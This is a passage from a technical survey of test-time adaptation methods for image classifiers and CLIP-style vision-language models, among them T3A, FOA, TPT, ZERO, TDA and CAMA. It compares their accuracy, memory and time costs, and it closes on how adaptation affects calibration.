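The comparison puts Tent at somewhat of a disadvantage. The lowest learning rate in the search was 0.001, with the Adam optimizer, while Wang and colleagues used 0.00025 with a different optimizer for ImageNet. LAME's average also depends mostly on the three of the seven scenarios that group related images. But the result shows how much Tent's accuracy can depend on tuning, which normally requires labels.

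LAME used about half as much time and memory as Tent in these tests. It was faster partly because this version of Tent ran the network a second time after each update.

### Changing the classifier: T3A

The last layer of a classifier usually holds one weight vector per class, and the logit for a class is the product of that vector with the image's features. The vector acts as a template for the class. Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021), in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, replace these templates with averages of test features. Their method, T3A, works as follows:

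1. Start a set for each class that contains only its original weight vector, scaled to length 1.
2. Label each new image with the original classifier, and add its features, also scaled to length 1, to the set for that class.
3. Remove the features whose predictions had the highest entropy.
4. Average each set to get the new template, and classify the image with the new templates.

Suppose the original templates are (1, 0) for truck and (0, 1) for bus. Fog rotates the features, so that two trucks lie at (0.8, 0.6) and two buses at (−0.28, 0.96). The original classifier still labels all four correctly, so T3A adds each to the right set. The next truck has features (0.6, 0.8), which score 0.6 for truck and 0.8 for bus with the original templates, so T3A adds it to the bus set. Averaging each set, including its original template, gives (0.87, 0.40) for truck and (0.01, 0.93) for bus. With these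 averages, the new truck scores 0.84 for truck and 0.75 for bus, so T3A classifies it as a truck.

T3A needs no learning rate and adds computation only in the last layer. Iwasawa and Matsuo tested it on four benchmarks in which a network trains on several kinds of image, such as photos and cartoons, and then classifies another kind, such as sketches. T3A raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 1.5 points and improved all ten networks in a wider test. *Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022) compared four methods, including Tent and SHOT, and found that only T3A improved accuracy on every dataset.

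T3A has a weaker record elsewhere. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, it raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 55.5% to 56.9%, but on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R it lowered accuracy from 59.5% to 58.0%. It also lowered the accuracy of a 6-bit version of the transformer on ImageNet-C from 47.7% to 45.4%. In their 2026 survey, Niu and colleagues say that templates like these work when the features form stable clusters, and that unbalanced classes or wrongly labeled features can degrade them.

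### Changing the input and the final features: FOA

In *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024) keep the weights fixed but search for an input prompt that reduces a loss. Their method, FOA, adds the prompt to a vision transformer's input as three vectors placed before the image's patches, about 2,300 numbers in total. The prompt affects the features in every later layer.

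Before deployment, FOA passes a small set of unlabeled source images through the network. It stores the mean and standard deviation, at each layer, of the vector that the transformer uses for classification. In the experiments, 32 images were enough. It then handles each test batch in five steps:

1. Draw 28 candidate prompts from a normal distribution.
2. Run the network on the batch once with each candidate.
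3. Score each candidate by the total prediction entropy plus λ times the gap between the batch's statistics and the stored ones, added up over the layers.
4. Output the predictions from the candidate with the lowest score.
5. Move the distribution towards the better candidates, and adjust its spread and shape.

The search procedure, covariance matrix adaptation, needs no gradient because it uses only the ranking of the scores. With λ = 0.4, a candidate with an entropy of 100 and a gap of 50 scores 120. A more confident candidate with an entropy of 80 and a gap of 150 scores 140, so FOA ranks the first candidate higher because its score is lower.

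FOA also shifts the features that enter the classifier. It keeps a running average of the test features, subtracts it from the source average, and adds the result to each image's features. If the source average is (1, 2) and the test average is (3, 1), FOA adds (−2, +1) to each image's features.

The measurements below are for a vision transformer on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The times are for 50,000 images on one graphics processor.

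| Method | Forward passes per image | Accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 1 | 55.5 | 119 | 819 |
| T3A | 1 | 56.9 | 235 | 957 |
| FOA's feature shift alone | 1 | 59.1 | 120 | 821 |
| Tent | 1, plus a backward pass | 59.6 | 259 | 5,165 |
| SAR | 1 or 2, plus up to 2 backward | 62.7 | 517 | 5,166 |
| FOA with 2 candidates | 2 | 59.6 | 255 | 830 |
| FOA with 6 candidates | 6 | 62.7 | 740 | 830 |
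| FOA with 28 candidates | 28 | 66.3 | 3,386 | 832 |

FOA saves memory, but with all 28 candidates it takes 13 times as long as Tent. The feature shift alone gains 3.6 points and adds one second of computation.

Much of FOA's lead over Tent comes from one corruption, fog, on which Tent's accuracy collapsed to 2.3%, compared with 65.7% for the source model and 73.4% for FOA. FOA's average lead is 6.7 points across all 15 corruptions, but 2.0 points when fog is excluded.

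FOA's accuracy depends more on its loss than on its search. With entropy as the only score, the search lowered accuracy to 44.9%. Using only the gap in statistics gave 63.4%, and using both gave 65.4% before the feature shift. When Niu and colleagues minimized the same combined loss by gradient descent on the normalization layers, accuracy reached 70.5%. A device that can run backpropagation would therefore reach higher accuracy by minimizing FOA's loss with gradient descent than with the search.

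The case for FOA is stronger with quantized models. It raised accuracy from 47.7% to 55.8% with 6 bits and from 54.1% to 63.5% with 8 bits, the latter above Tent's 59.6% on the full-precision network. Niu and colleagues report using up to 24 times less memory, but that figure relies on 208 MB for the 8-bit network, which they estimated as a quarter of the full-precision network's memory use. Their measurements at full precision show a saving of about six times.

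FOA works less well on convolutional networks, where a change to the input has mostly local effects. On severe Gaussian noise, a ResNet-50's accuracy was 3.0% without adaptation, 16.0% with BN adaptation, 22.6% with FOA and 29.4% with Tent.

### Forward-only methods since FOA

Several later methods reduce the number of forward passes. ZOA, from *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (2025), uses two per image and changes the scale and shift parameters of the normalization layers. Two passes are enough to compare the loss at two parameter settings, which gives a rough estimate of the slope along the line between them.

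*Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) introduces PACE and compares it with the earlier methods on two vision transformers, ViT-B and DeiT-B. The last column covers DomainNet, where the shift is in image style. CoTTA is a gradient-based method that trains a student network to match a teacher.

| Method | Backpropagation | ImageNet-C, ViT-B | ImageNet-C, DeiT-B | DomainNet, ViT-B |
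|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | no | 55.5 | 51.6 | 53.1 |
| Tent | yes | 61.7 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| CoTTA | yes | 58.4 | 55.4 | 62.0 |
| FOA | no | 65.0 | 61.3 | 56.0 |
| ZOA, 2 passes | no | 61.5 | 56.9 | 55.8 |
| ZOA, 28 passes | no | 66.3 | 61.7 | 56.5 |
| PACE | no | 67.0 | 62.7 | 57.0 |

With two forward passes, ZOA is about as accurate as Tent on ImageNet-C, but it needs 28 passes to overtake FOA. PACE is the most accurate method on both networks on ImageNet-C, and it reached 65.0% accuracy on an 8-bit ViT-B. But on DomainNet, CoTTA beats every forward-only method on ViT-B by at least five percentage points.

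Other methods avoid rerunning the full network. *NEO* (2025) re-centers the features without any optimization, much like FOA's feature shift. On a ResNet-50, it improved accuracy in some cases where every other method tested lowered it. ELaTTA, from *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025), searches over a few coefficients that alter the features, using the classifier to score candidates. It can adapt to one image at a time, a setting in which FOA's batch statistics are unreliable. In a test with larger batches, it used 88% less memory than ROID, a gradient-based method, but was 1.4 points less accurate. For vision-language models, *Efficient Test Time Adaptation of Vision Language Models* (2024) uses a stored queue of test features and their predicted labels instead of training.

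### Measured costs on small devices

In an early study, *Benchmarking Test-Time Unsupervised Deep Neural Network Adaptation on Edge Devices*, Bhardwaj, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2022) compared BN adaptation with entropy minimization on three small computers. The next table shows results for a wide residual network on one batch of 50 CIFAR-10-C images, including the time and energy for prediction.

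| | No adaptation | BN adaptation | Entropy minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 18.3% | 15.2% | 12.4% |
| Ultra96 board, processor only | 3.58 s, 4.5 J | 3.95 s, 4.9 J | 13.35 s, 14.4 J |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 2.0–2.4 s, 5.0 J | 2.59 s, 6.0 J | 7.97 s, 19.1 J |
| Jetson Xavier NX, graphics processor | 0.10 s, 1.0 J | 0.31 s, 3.0 J | 0.82 s, 8.0 J |

Entropy minimization took about three times as long as BN adaptation on every device. BN adaptation added almost no time on the two slower computers but tripled the time on the graphics processor.

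A network's file size is a poor guide to the memory it needs for adaptation. The ResNeXt in the study took up 26 MB, but with batches of 100 images, entropy minimization needed 3.1 GB for intermediate values, more than the Ultra96 board's 2 GB. Networks designed for phones can also be slow to adapt. MobileNet-V2 has over six times as many batch-normalization parameters as the wide residual network, and BN adaptation raised its time per batch on the Xavier from 0.07 to 0.58 seconds.

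Gradient-based adaptation still slows inference on newer hardware. In *Tempora* (2026), methods such as Tent and SAR took 2.7 to 6.1 times as long as ordinary inference on a Raspberry Pi 5, and roughly one to three times as long on a desktop graphics processor. Results from a server can therefore understate the delay on a small device.

Forward-only methods can need very little extra memory. ELaTTA raised peak memory on a Raspberry Pi 5 from 1,081 to 1,109 MB. Methods with backpropagation also have to store gradients, intermediate values and optimizer state, as the 2026 study of quantized transformers notes. One of them, SPA, was more accurate than the study's own single-pass method, but it ran three forward passes and a backward pass per batch and needed too much memory for the small devices that quantized models are meant for. *FORGE* (2026) applies forward-only adaptation to integer-only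 vision models on microcontrollers.

### What fixed features cannot recover

LAME and T3A can use only the differences between classes that remain in the final features. Suppose one feature separates trucks from buses, with class means of +2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. With the boundary at 0 and equally common classes, the error is 2.3%. If fog adds 3 to every value, the error rises to 42%, but moving the boundary to 3 restores it to 2.3%. If fog instead pulls the means to +0.5 and −0.5 without changing the standard deviation, even the best boundary gives an error of 31%.

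In a batch of only trucks, LAME could still correct many of those errors, because most neighbors would have the right label. But this correction would rely on the order of the stream, and LAME would also relabel a lone bus as a truck. FOA's feature shift can't separate the merged classes either, because adding the same vector to every image's features leaves the distances between them unchanged. BN adaptation and FOA's prompt act on earlier layers, so they may keep the classes from merging if the images still contain the difference between them.

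How much useful information the features lose depends on the shift. Iwasawa and Matsuo measured this on VLCS, a collection of four photographic datasets, by training on labeled images from the new domain. Retraining only the last layer raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.9%, and retraining the whole network raised it to 84.7%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the features, and T3A's small average gain is probably due more to the lack of labels than to the fixed features.

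Image corruptions may do more damage to the features. On glass blur, T3A raised the vision transformer's accuracy only from 35.6% to 37.8%, while FOA reached 56.7%. But T3A also learns from wrong labels when the model makes many errors, so this gap doesn't show how much the classes' features overlapped. Retraining the last layer on labeled, blurred images would distinguish between the two explanations.

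## Test-time prompt tuning of vision-language models

A vision-language model is trained on pairs of images and texts. It computes a template for each class from the class's name, whereas the classifiers that T3A adjusts store their templates. A user can therefore adapt the model by changing the text it receives.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP, the model in most of this research, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Training gives an image and its caption similar vectors, or embeddings. To classify a picture from the car, the user writes one prompt per class, such as "a photo of a truck" and "a photo of a bus". The text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, the image encoder does the same for the picture, and CLIP computes the cosine similarity s_k between the picture and each prompt k. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

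p_k = exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

The temperature τ is small, so dividing by it magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose the similarities for truck, bus and car are 0.28, 0.26 and 0.25, and τ is 0.01. The logits are then 28, 26 and 25, and the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labeled images of the classes. To add a class, the user adds a prompt. Accuracy also depends on the prompt's wording. On ImageNet, one version of CLIP was right 66.7% of the time with the prompt "a photo of a" and 68.3% with 80 handwritten prompts combined.

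### TPT: tuning the prompt on one image

In *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) adapt the prompt instead of the normalization layers. They argue that fine-tuning the network can distort the features CLIP learned from a large, varied dataset, whereas tuning the prompt changes only the input. They also point out that Tent needs more than one image and that adapting batch normalization restricts the choice of network.

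The text encoder receives each word of "a photo of a" as a vector, and these four vectors can take values that don't correspond to any real word. All classes share the four vectors, but changing them moves each class's text embedding differently, which can change the predicted class.

Their method, TPT, handles each image as follows:

1. Start from the vectors for "a photo of a".
2. Make 63 random crops of the image and add the original, for a total of 64 views.
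3. Classify every view and keep the 10% with the lowest entropy, which is six views.
4. Average their probabilities and compute the marginal entropy, as in MEMO.
5. Take one gradient step on the four vectors to lower it.
6. Classify the original image with the new prompt, then reset the prompt.

The filter in step 3 removes crops that miss the object. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, average accuracy on four variants of ImageNet was 40.7% without adaptation, 42.3% with TPT but no filter, and 43.9% with the filter. In a separate test without the filter, tuning the prompt helped more than tuning the text encoder, the image encoder or the whole model, and tuning the image encoder was worst.

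The table gives accuracy for CLIP with a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). CoOp learns a prompt from 16 labeled ImageNet images per class. ZERO, in the last row, is a later method that does no tuning.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 66.7 | 60.9 | 47.9 | 74.0 | 46.1 |
| 80 prompts combined | 68.3 | 61.9 | 49.9 | 77.7 | 48.2 |
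| CoOp | 71.5 | 64.2 | 49.7 | 75.2 | 48.0 |
| TPT | 69.0 | 63.5 | 54.8 | 77.1 | 47.9 |
| ZERO | 69.3 | 64.2 | 59.6 | 77.2 | 48.4 |

TPT gained 3.6 points on average over the four variants, and nearly half of that gain came from ImageNet-A. On artistic renditions and sketches, the 80 handwritten prompts without adaptation did slightly better than TPT.

Shu and colleagues also tested ten datasets with other classes, such as flowers, aircraft and satellite images. TPT raised average accuracy from 63.6% to 65.1%, about as much as a prompt trained on ImageNet did. Trained prompts can transfer badly to other datasets, a problem TPT avoids by starting afresh with each image. With the ResNet-50, for example, a prompt trained on textures lowered accuracy on flowers from 61.8% to 33.4%.

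The gradient has to pass back through the text encoder for every class, so the time and memory needed grow with the number of classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, TPT took 0.57 seconds per image and used 17.7 GB of memory on one graphics processor. At that speed, 50,000 images take about eight hours.

### ZERO: voting instead of tuning

Farina, Franchi and colleagues, in *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, argue that the gradient step is mostly unnecessary. Their argument has three premises:

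- Lowering the marginal entropy seldom changes which class the averaged prediction favors.
- The averaged prediction is right more often than the prediction for the original image alone.
- Cropping makes CLIP overconfident, so a view's top class is more trustworthy than its probability.

If all three hold, a system can skip the tuning and classify by a vote over the views. ZERO makes the same 64 views, keeps the most confident 30%, and sets the softmax temperature to (almost) zero. Each view's top class then has a probability of 1, and ZERO predicts the class with the most votes. Suppose the probability of "truck" in five views is 0.55, 0.6, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.01, and the rest goes to "bus". The average for truck is 0.36, which favors bus, but truck wins the vote by three to two.

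Farina and colleagues prove the first premise only for the case where the entropy reaches its global minimum, with all the probability on one class. They also assume, in effect, that the class that was originally most probable still has a probability above zero, so it must be that one class. In practice, TPT takes one gradient step, which doesn't reach the minimum, so the premise depends on their measurements on ImageNet and its four variants.

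The second premise comes from the theory of voting. With two classes and five independent views, the majority is wrong 32% of the time if each view is wrong 40% of the time, and 68% of the time if each is wrong 60% of the time. But views of one image are not independent, since thick fog obscures the object in all of them. Farina and colleagues checked the premise by averaging predictions over different photographs of the same class, which doesn't test the effect of dependence between views of one image.

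ZERO nevertheless beat TPT on all five test sets in the table, by 4.8 points on ImageNet-A and by less than a point on the others. It took 0.06 seconds per image and 1.4 GB of memory. On the ten datasets with other classes, it averaged 64.2%, compared with 64.8% for TPT in the same study. The deficit came from satellite images, on which ZERO lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 34.3%. On the other nine datasets, it averaged 0.3 points higher than TPT.

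### Why the gradient step does so little

In *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) measured the contribution of each stage of this procedure on ImageNet-A, using their own implementation. Selecting the confident views added 18.9 points, the way of combining them added 2.1 points, and the gradient step changed the result by −0.03 points. Selection added more than the total gain over unadapted CLIP, so combining the crops without a good selection must do worse than classifying the original image.

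They also derive the gradient. Let z_jc be the logit of class c for view j, p_jc its probability, p̄ the average over N views, and L the entropy of that average. Then

∂L/∂z_jc = −(1/N) Σ_c′ p_jc p_jc′ ln(p̄_c / p̄_c′)

For each pair of classes, the logarithm favors the class with the higher average probability. The product p_jc p_jc′ is close to zero unless the view gives both classes some probability. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a product of 0.24, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0099, so the more confident view contributes about 24 times less to the gradient. Because the filter keeps the most confident views, it keeps those that contribute least to the update.

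The entropy filter does little better than random selection on many of the images that the averaged prediction gets wrong. Sukumar and Thayasiyam looked at images that the averaged prediction got wrong even though at least one view was classified correctly, which made up 49% to 73% of all errors. On these images, a correct view had lower entropy than an incorrect one only 50% of the time, compared with 79% over all images. Selecting views by entropy classified 20.2% of these images correctly, compared with 17.2% for random selection and 84.0% for selection using the true labels.

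Ranking the views partly by how much of the image they contain raised average accuracy on 15 datasets from 63.2% to 64.2%. Sukumar and Thayasiyam have no explanation for this gain, and they tuned two settings for their rule but none for the baseline.

### What tuning can still add

TPT classifies the original image with the new prompt, while ZERO returns the result of the vote across the views. A gradient step can therefore improve TPT's answer by moving the prediction for the original image towards the average prediction over the views, even if that average doesn't change.

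Results in Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, fit this account. They ran more than 20 methods in one codebase. On ImageNet-A, TPT scored 52.0% with one step and 56.1% with 20 steps, which took 15 times as long. ZERO scored 56.1% without any steps. (Both methods scored lower than in the original papers, partly because this benchmark used a different augmentation.)

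Tuning may improve accuracy more when it can change each class separately. TPS, which learns a shift for each class's text embedding, averaged 63.0% on the four ImageNet variants, compared with 60.9% for ZERO and 59.9% for TPT. But TPS also starts from class descriptions written by GPT-4. With a learning rate 50 times lower than usual, it still scored 52.0% on ImageNet-A, four points above ordinary CLIP, so the descriptions probably explain part of its lead.

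Voting can also reduce accuracy more than tuning does. On ImageNet-C images with severe Gaussian noise, CLIP's accuracy was 13.3% without adaptation, 8.9% with TPT and 3.8% with ZERO. The most confident views of a noisy image are apparently often wrong.

Tuning can also learn a concept from examples, which voting can't. Each task in the Bongard-HOI benchmark provides some pictures that show an interaction, such as a person riding a bike, and others that don't. The model must decide whether a new picture shows the interaction. Shu and colleagues tuned the prompt and two artificial class names on each task's labeled examples and scored 66.6%, compared with 62.5% for the best earlier method. Unlike the other experiments, this one uses labels at test time.

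### Images with several correct labels

If a street scene contains a truck and a cyclist, a system that lists everything in view should report both. But softmax probabilities sum to one, so minimizing entropy tends to raise the probability of one label and lower the others.

Suppose CLIP gives a picture of a truck and a cyclist probabilities of 0.6 for truck, 0.3 for cyclist and 0.1 for dog. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits to reduce entropy changes these to 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08. The cyclist becomes less probable even though it is in the picture. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization*, call this effect inevitable, which is slightly too strong because a step can raise both probabilities when the second is almost as high as the first. They also found that TPT's benefit shrinks as the number of labels per image grows.

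Their remedy treats the top k labels as one. Before computing the entropy, it adds a constant to each of the top k logits so that they all equal the highest, and it treats these constants as fixed when computing the gradient. With k = 2, the example's probabilities become 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. A gradient step now raises the logits for truck and cyclist equally. Applied to the original logits, the same step gives probabilities of 0.61, 0.31 and 0.08, so both correct labels gain.

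The system must also estimate k. For each view, Wu and colleagues retrieve the most similar caption from a collection written by a language model and count the classes it mentions. A caption about a truck, a car and a suitcase gives k = 3. They also tune a second prompt on the captions themselves, whose labels are known. They report better results than CLIP and earlier adaptation methods on three multi-label datasets. If a caption mentions too many objects, the method would presumably strengthen labels for absent objects.

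### Learning from earlier images

TPT and ZERO discard everything they learn from an image before the next one arrives. Keeping TPT's prompt between images doesn't work. When Huang and colleagues stopped resetting the prompt on ImageNet-A, accuracy was 50.6% on the first 500 images, 8.8% by the fifth 500, and 3.3% at the end. When they used the true labels to select only views that CLIP classified correctly, accuracy stayed near 60% or above. The collapse therefore came from adapting to misclassified views, not from the length of the stream.

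TDA, the method from *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, avoids this risk by leaving the prompt and network unchanged. It stores the embeddings of a few confidently classified test images for each class, three in Huang and colleagues' tests. A new image gets a higher score for a class if it resembles that class's stored images. If CLIP scores "bus" slightly above "truck" for a foggy picture that closely resembles three stored truck images, the extra score can change the answer to "truck". TDA also stores less certain images and uses them to lower the scores of easily confused classes.

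Errors can still enter the store. TDA scored 49.5% on ImageNet-A when the easiest images came first and 48.1% when the hardest did.

BATCLIP, published in 2025, updates the scale and shift parameters of the normalization layers in both encoders on each batch, and moves the average image embedding of each predicted class towards that class's text embedding. The table gives average accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/16 in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, and peak memory where reported. In these results, DeYO, the filtering method that shuffles patches, adapts CLIP's normalization layers.

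| Method | Four ImageNet variants | Ten other datasets | ImageNet-C, highest severity | Memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 | 0.75 |
| TPT | 59.9 | 65.0 | 25.6 | 3.80 |
| ZERO | 60.9 | 64.1 | 23.0 | 1.78 |
| TDA | 58.5 | 66.5 | 27.9 | 1.34 |
| BATCLIP | 57.5 | 64.1 | 30.9 | 8.54 |
| DeYO | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 | not given |

Each approach does best on a different kind of shift. Averaging views helps when the classes are familiar but the images are unusual. Stored images help on specialized datasets, although almost half of TDA's gain there comes from satellite images. Adapting the normalization layers helps most with corruptions and hardly at all with other shifts, which agrees with Burns and Steinhardt's conclusion about changes in local image statistics. The case for adapting prompts instead of normalization layers is therefore weak when the shift is a corruption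 such as fog.

BATCLIP was unreliable with a ResNet-50. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 58.2% to 36.4%.

Methods that use the stream also depend on its contents. Zanella and colleagues objected in 2025 that many of them assume particular batch sizes and numbers of classes present. When Huang and colleagues grouped images by class, most methods performed about as well as unadapted CLIP or worse as the grouping became stronger. They didn't collapse as Tent often does, but they didn't use the fact that neighboring images shared a class.

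StatA and MOON, two methods for such streams, classify the images in a batch jointly. They reached 53.5% and 71.0%, respectively, when each class arrived in one block. StatA's advantage depends on that order. In Kang and Guo's experiments on ImageNet-C, it scored 23.5% or 24.7%, depending on its settings, compared with 24.5% for unadapted CLIP.

### CAMA: keeping the predictions spread out

Kang and Guo proposed CAMA in November 2026 to prevent the collapse that their bound on the dominant class describes. The collapse begins when corruption makes image embeddings so similar that CLIP favors a few classes. Severe Gaussian noise raised the average cosine similarity between embeddings of CIFAR-10 images from 0.79 to 0.92.

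CAMA updates the scale and shift parameters of both encoders to minimize

L = mean entropy + λ KL(p̄ ‖ π)

Here p̄ is the average prediction for the batch and π is the estimated frequency of each class. SHOT's diversity term favors equal class frequencies, while CAMA draws the predictions towards π.

CAMA estimates π from the first few batches, before any update. It uses only the order in which CLIP ranks the classes, because averaging CLIP's probabilities would copy its bias into π. For each image, the top class gets a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to one. With three classes, the weights are 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. If noise makes CLIP assign "truck" a probability of 0.99 for every image, the average weight for truck is still 0.55. Two further constants bring the estimates closer together.

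To set λ, CAMA divides the size of the entropy gradient by that of the KL gradient, so that neither term dominates. It then shrinks this ratio λ₀ for small batches:

λ = 1 + (λ₀ − 1) × B/(B + K − 1)

B is the batch size and K the number of classes. If λ₀ = 5, a batch of 200 with ten classes gives λ = 4.83, while a batch of 64 with 1,000 classes gives λ = 1.24. The correction helps most when batches are very small. With four images per batch, it raised accuracy by 7 points on CIFAR-10-C and 21 on CIFAR-100-C.

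Kang and Guo prove that a collapsed model can't minimize this loss in the worst case, when every image in the batch has the same prediction p. The loss is then

H(p) + λ KL(p ‖ π) = (λ − 1) Σ p_k ln p_k − λ Σ p_k ln π_k

For λ > 1, this equals (λ − 1) KL(p ‖ p†) plus a constant, where p†_k is proportional to π_k raised to the power λ/(λ − 1). The only minimum is p = p†, which gives every class some probability, whereas every minimum of the entropy alone puts all the probability on one class.

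The guarantee is weaker when λ is close to 1, because one class can dominate even though every class keeps some probability. If π is 0.6 for truck and 0.4 for bus, the minimum is at 0.69 and 0.31 for λ = 2, but at 0.89 and 0.11 for λ = 1.24.

The next table gives accuracy at the highest severity for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. Mint is an earlier method that pushes apart the embeddings of different predicted classes.

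| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.2 | 35.8 | 24.5 |
| Tent | 62.0 | 38.0 | 25.2 |
| TPT | 63.6 | 36.2 | 24.9 |
| BATCLIP | 73.9 | 42.1 | 30.7 |
| Mint | 73.7 | 44.5 | 32.4 |
| CAMA | 79.5 | 48.8 | 34.9 |

Both terms of the loss are necessary. Accuracy on ImageNet-C fell to 16.4% without the mutual-information term, which rewards confident and varied predictions, and to 23.4% when Kang and Guo replaced the ranks with average probabilities.

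Using the true class frequencies as π gave almost exactly the same accuracy as estimating them. But the classes in these benchmarks are about equally common, so the test doesn't show that CAMA can estimate unequal frequencies. When images arrive in runs of one class, CAMA needs a memory of past images.

It is also unclear whether CAMA is the best method for corrupted images. Kang and Guo's main comparison leaves out DeYO, which scored 35.0% on ImageNet-C in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, about the same as CAMA's 34.9%. The two studies used different setups, so only a direct comparison could settle this.

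### Stronger vision-language models

Kang and Guo tested CAMA on seven models. SigLIP differs from CLIP in its training loss, MetaCLIP in its selection of training data, and EVA-CLIP in its training recipe. ConvNeXt-CLIP has a convolutional image encoder. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C for CLIP and these four models.

| Model | Unadapted | Tent | Best other method | CAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
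| CLIP | 24.5 | 25.2 | 32.4 (Mint) | 34.9 |
| SigLIP | 27.9 | 28.7 | 33.3 (Mint) | 37.2 |
| MetaCLIP | 31.5 | 33.0 | 36.3 (Mint) | 39.9 |
| EVA-CLIP | 37.0 | 38.3 | 43.9 (SAR) | 50.4 |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 27.2 | 12.3 | 35.8 (BATCLIP) | 38.6 |

CAMA also improves the stronger models. EVA-CLIP, the most accurate before adaptation, gains 13.4 points, the most of any model. On CIFAR-10-C, EVA-CLIP gains less than CLIP, 9.6 points compared with 18.3, but it starts with fewer errors, and CAMA removes about half of each model's errors.

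However, stronger models can still collapse. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent collapsed on some corruptions with every model except MetaCLIP. In those runs, it lowered EVA-CLIP's average accuracy from 73.8% to 44.2%, while CAMA raised it to 86.2%.

Voting over views also helps a larger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14. Farina and colleagues used the smaller ViT-B/16 to select the views and the larger model to classify them. Average accuracy on ImageNet and its four variants rose from 70.7% to 73.6%, compared with 59.1% to 63.7% when the smaller model did both. ZERO removed about a tenth of the errors in both cases, though the larger model gained fewer percentage points.

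## Calibration and overconfidence after adaptation

A system often uses a classifier's confidence as well as its answer. For example, a car might hand control to its driver when confidence is low. Adaptation changes both the answers and the confidence, but accuracy measures only the answers.

Confidence here means the probability of the predicted class. A model is calibrated if, among all its predictions with confidence p, a share p are correct. The usual measure of how far a model falls short of this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts m predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

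ECE = Σ_k (|B_k| / m) × |acc(B_k) − conf(B_k)|

Here |B_k| is the number of predictions in bin k, acc(B_k) is their accuracy, and conf(B_k) is their mean confidence. The table shows an example with 100 images and two bins.

| Bin | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 75% | 40 | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Confidence of 75% or more | 60 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

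The ECE is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 points. Overall, mean confidence is 78% and accuracy is 74%, a difference of only 4 points, because underconfidence in one bin partly cancels overconfidence in the other. The ECE is never smaller than this difference.

ECE depends on the number of bins, and it can hide differences between classes. Suppose a bin with 80% confidence holds equal numbers of trucks and buses, and the model gets 90% of the trucks and 70% of the buses right. This bin adds nothing to the ECE because its overall accuracy is also 80%. *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports *static calibration error*, which groups predictions by class as well as by confidence and so includes both gaps.

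### Entropy, accuracy and calibration

Low entropy, high accuracy and good calibration are different properties. On a balanced test set with ten classes, a model that gives every class a probability of 10% has the highest possible entropy and an accuracy of 10%, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

Adaptation can also improve accuracy while harming calibration. Suppose it raises accuracy from 60% to 70% and mean confidence from 65% to 90%. The model makes fewer errors, but its mean confidence now exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points, up from 5.

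### Whether minimizing entropy must cause overconfidence

The argument that entropy minimization must make a classifier overconfident has two premises: the loss contains no labels, and it keeps falling until every prediction is certain. A prediction with entropy H has a top probability of at least e^(−H), so as the mean entropy approaches zero, mean confidence approaches 100%. The expected calibration error (ECE) then approaches the error rate. A model that misclassifies 30% of images would end with an ECE of 30 percentage points.

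This describes the end of the process, but a user can stop adapting long before that. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tracked Tent's calibration error on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. The error rose throughout the run and ended about three times as high as it began, although the noise never changed, so fewer steps would have done less damage. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) reports that confidence climbs faster as corruption becomes more severe, which is also when more predictions are wrong.

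Updating only a few parameters does little to prevent overconfidence. In a standard vision transformer, doubling γ and β in the last normalization layer doubles the logits, apart from any bias in the classifier. This makes every prediction more confident without changing most of the predicted classes. Chen and colleagues found that the length of the logit vector grew rapidly while Tent adapted a ResNet-50 to snowy images.

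Filtering out uncertain images, as EATA does, improves calibration somewhat. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration on images with severe Gaussian noise. With a ResNet-50, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 11.7 points for Tent and 10.5 for EATA. With a vision transformer, it was 24.1 and 10.6. But the filter only selects images and doesn't limit how confident the model becomes about them.

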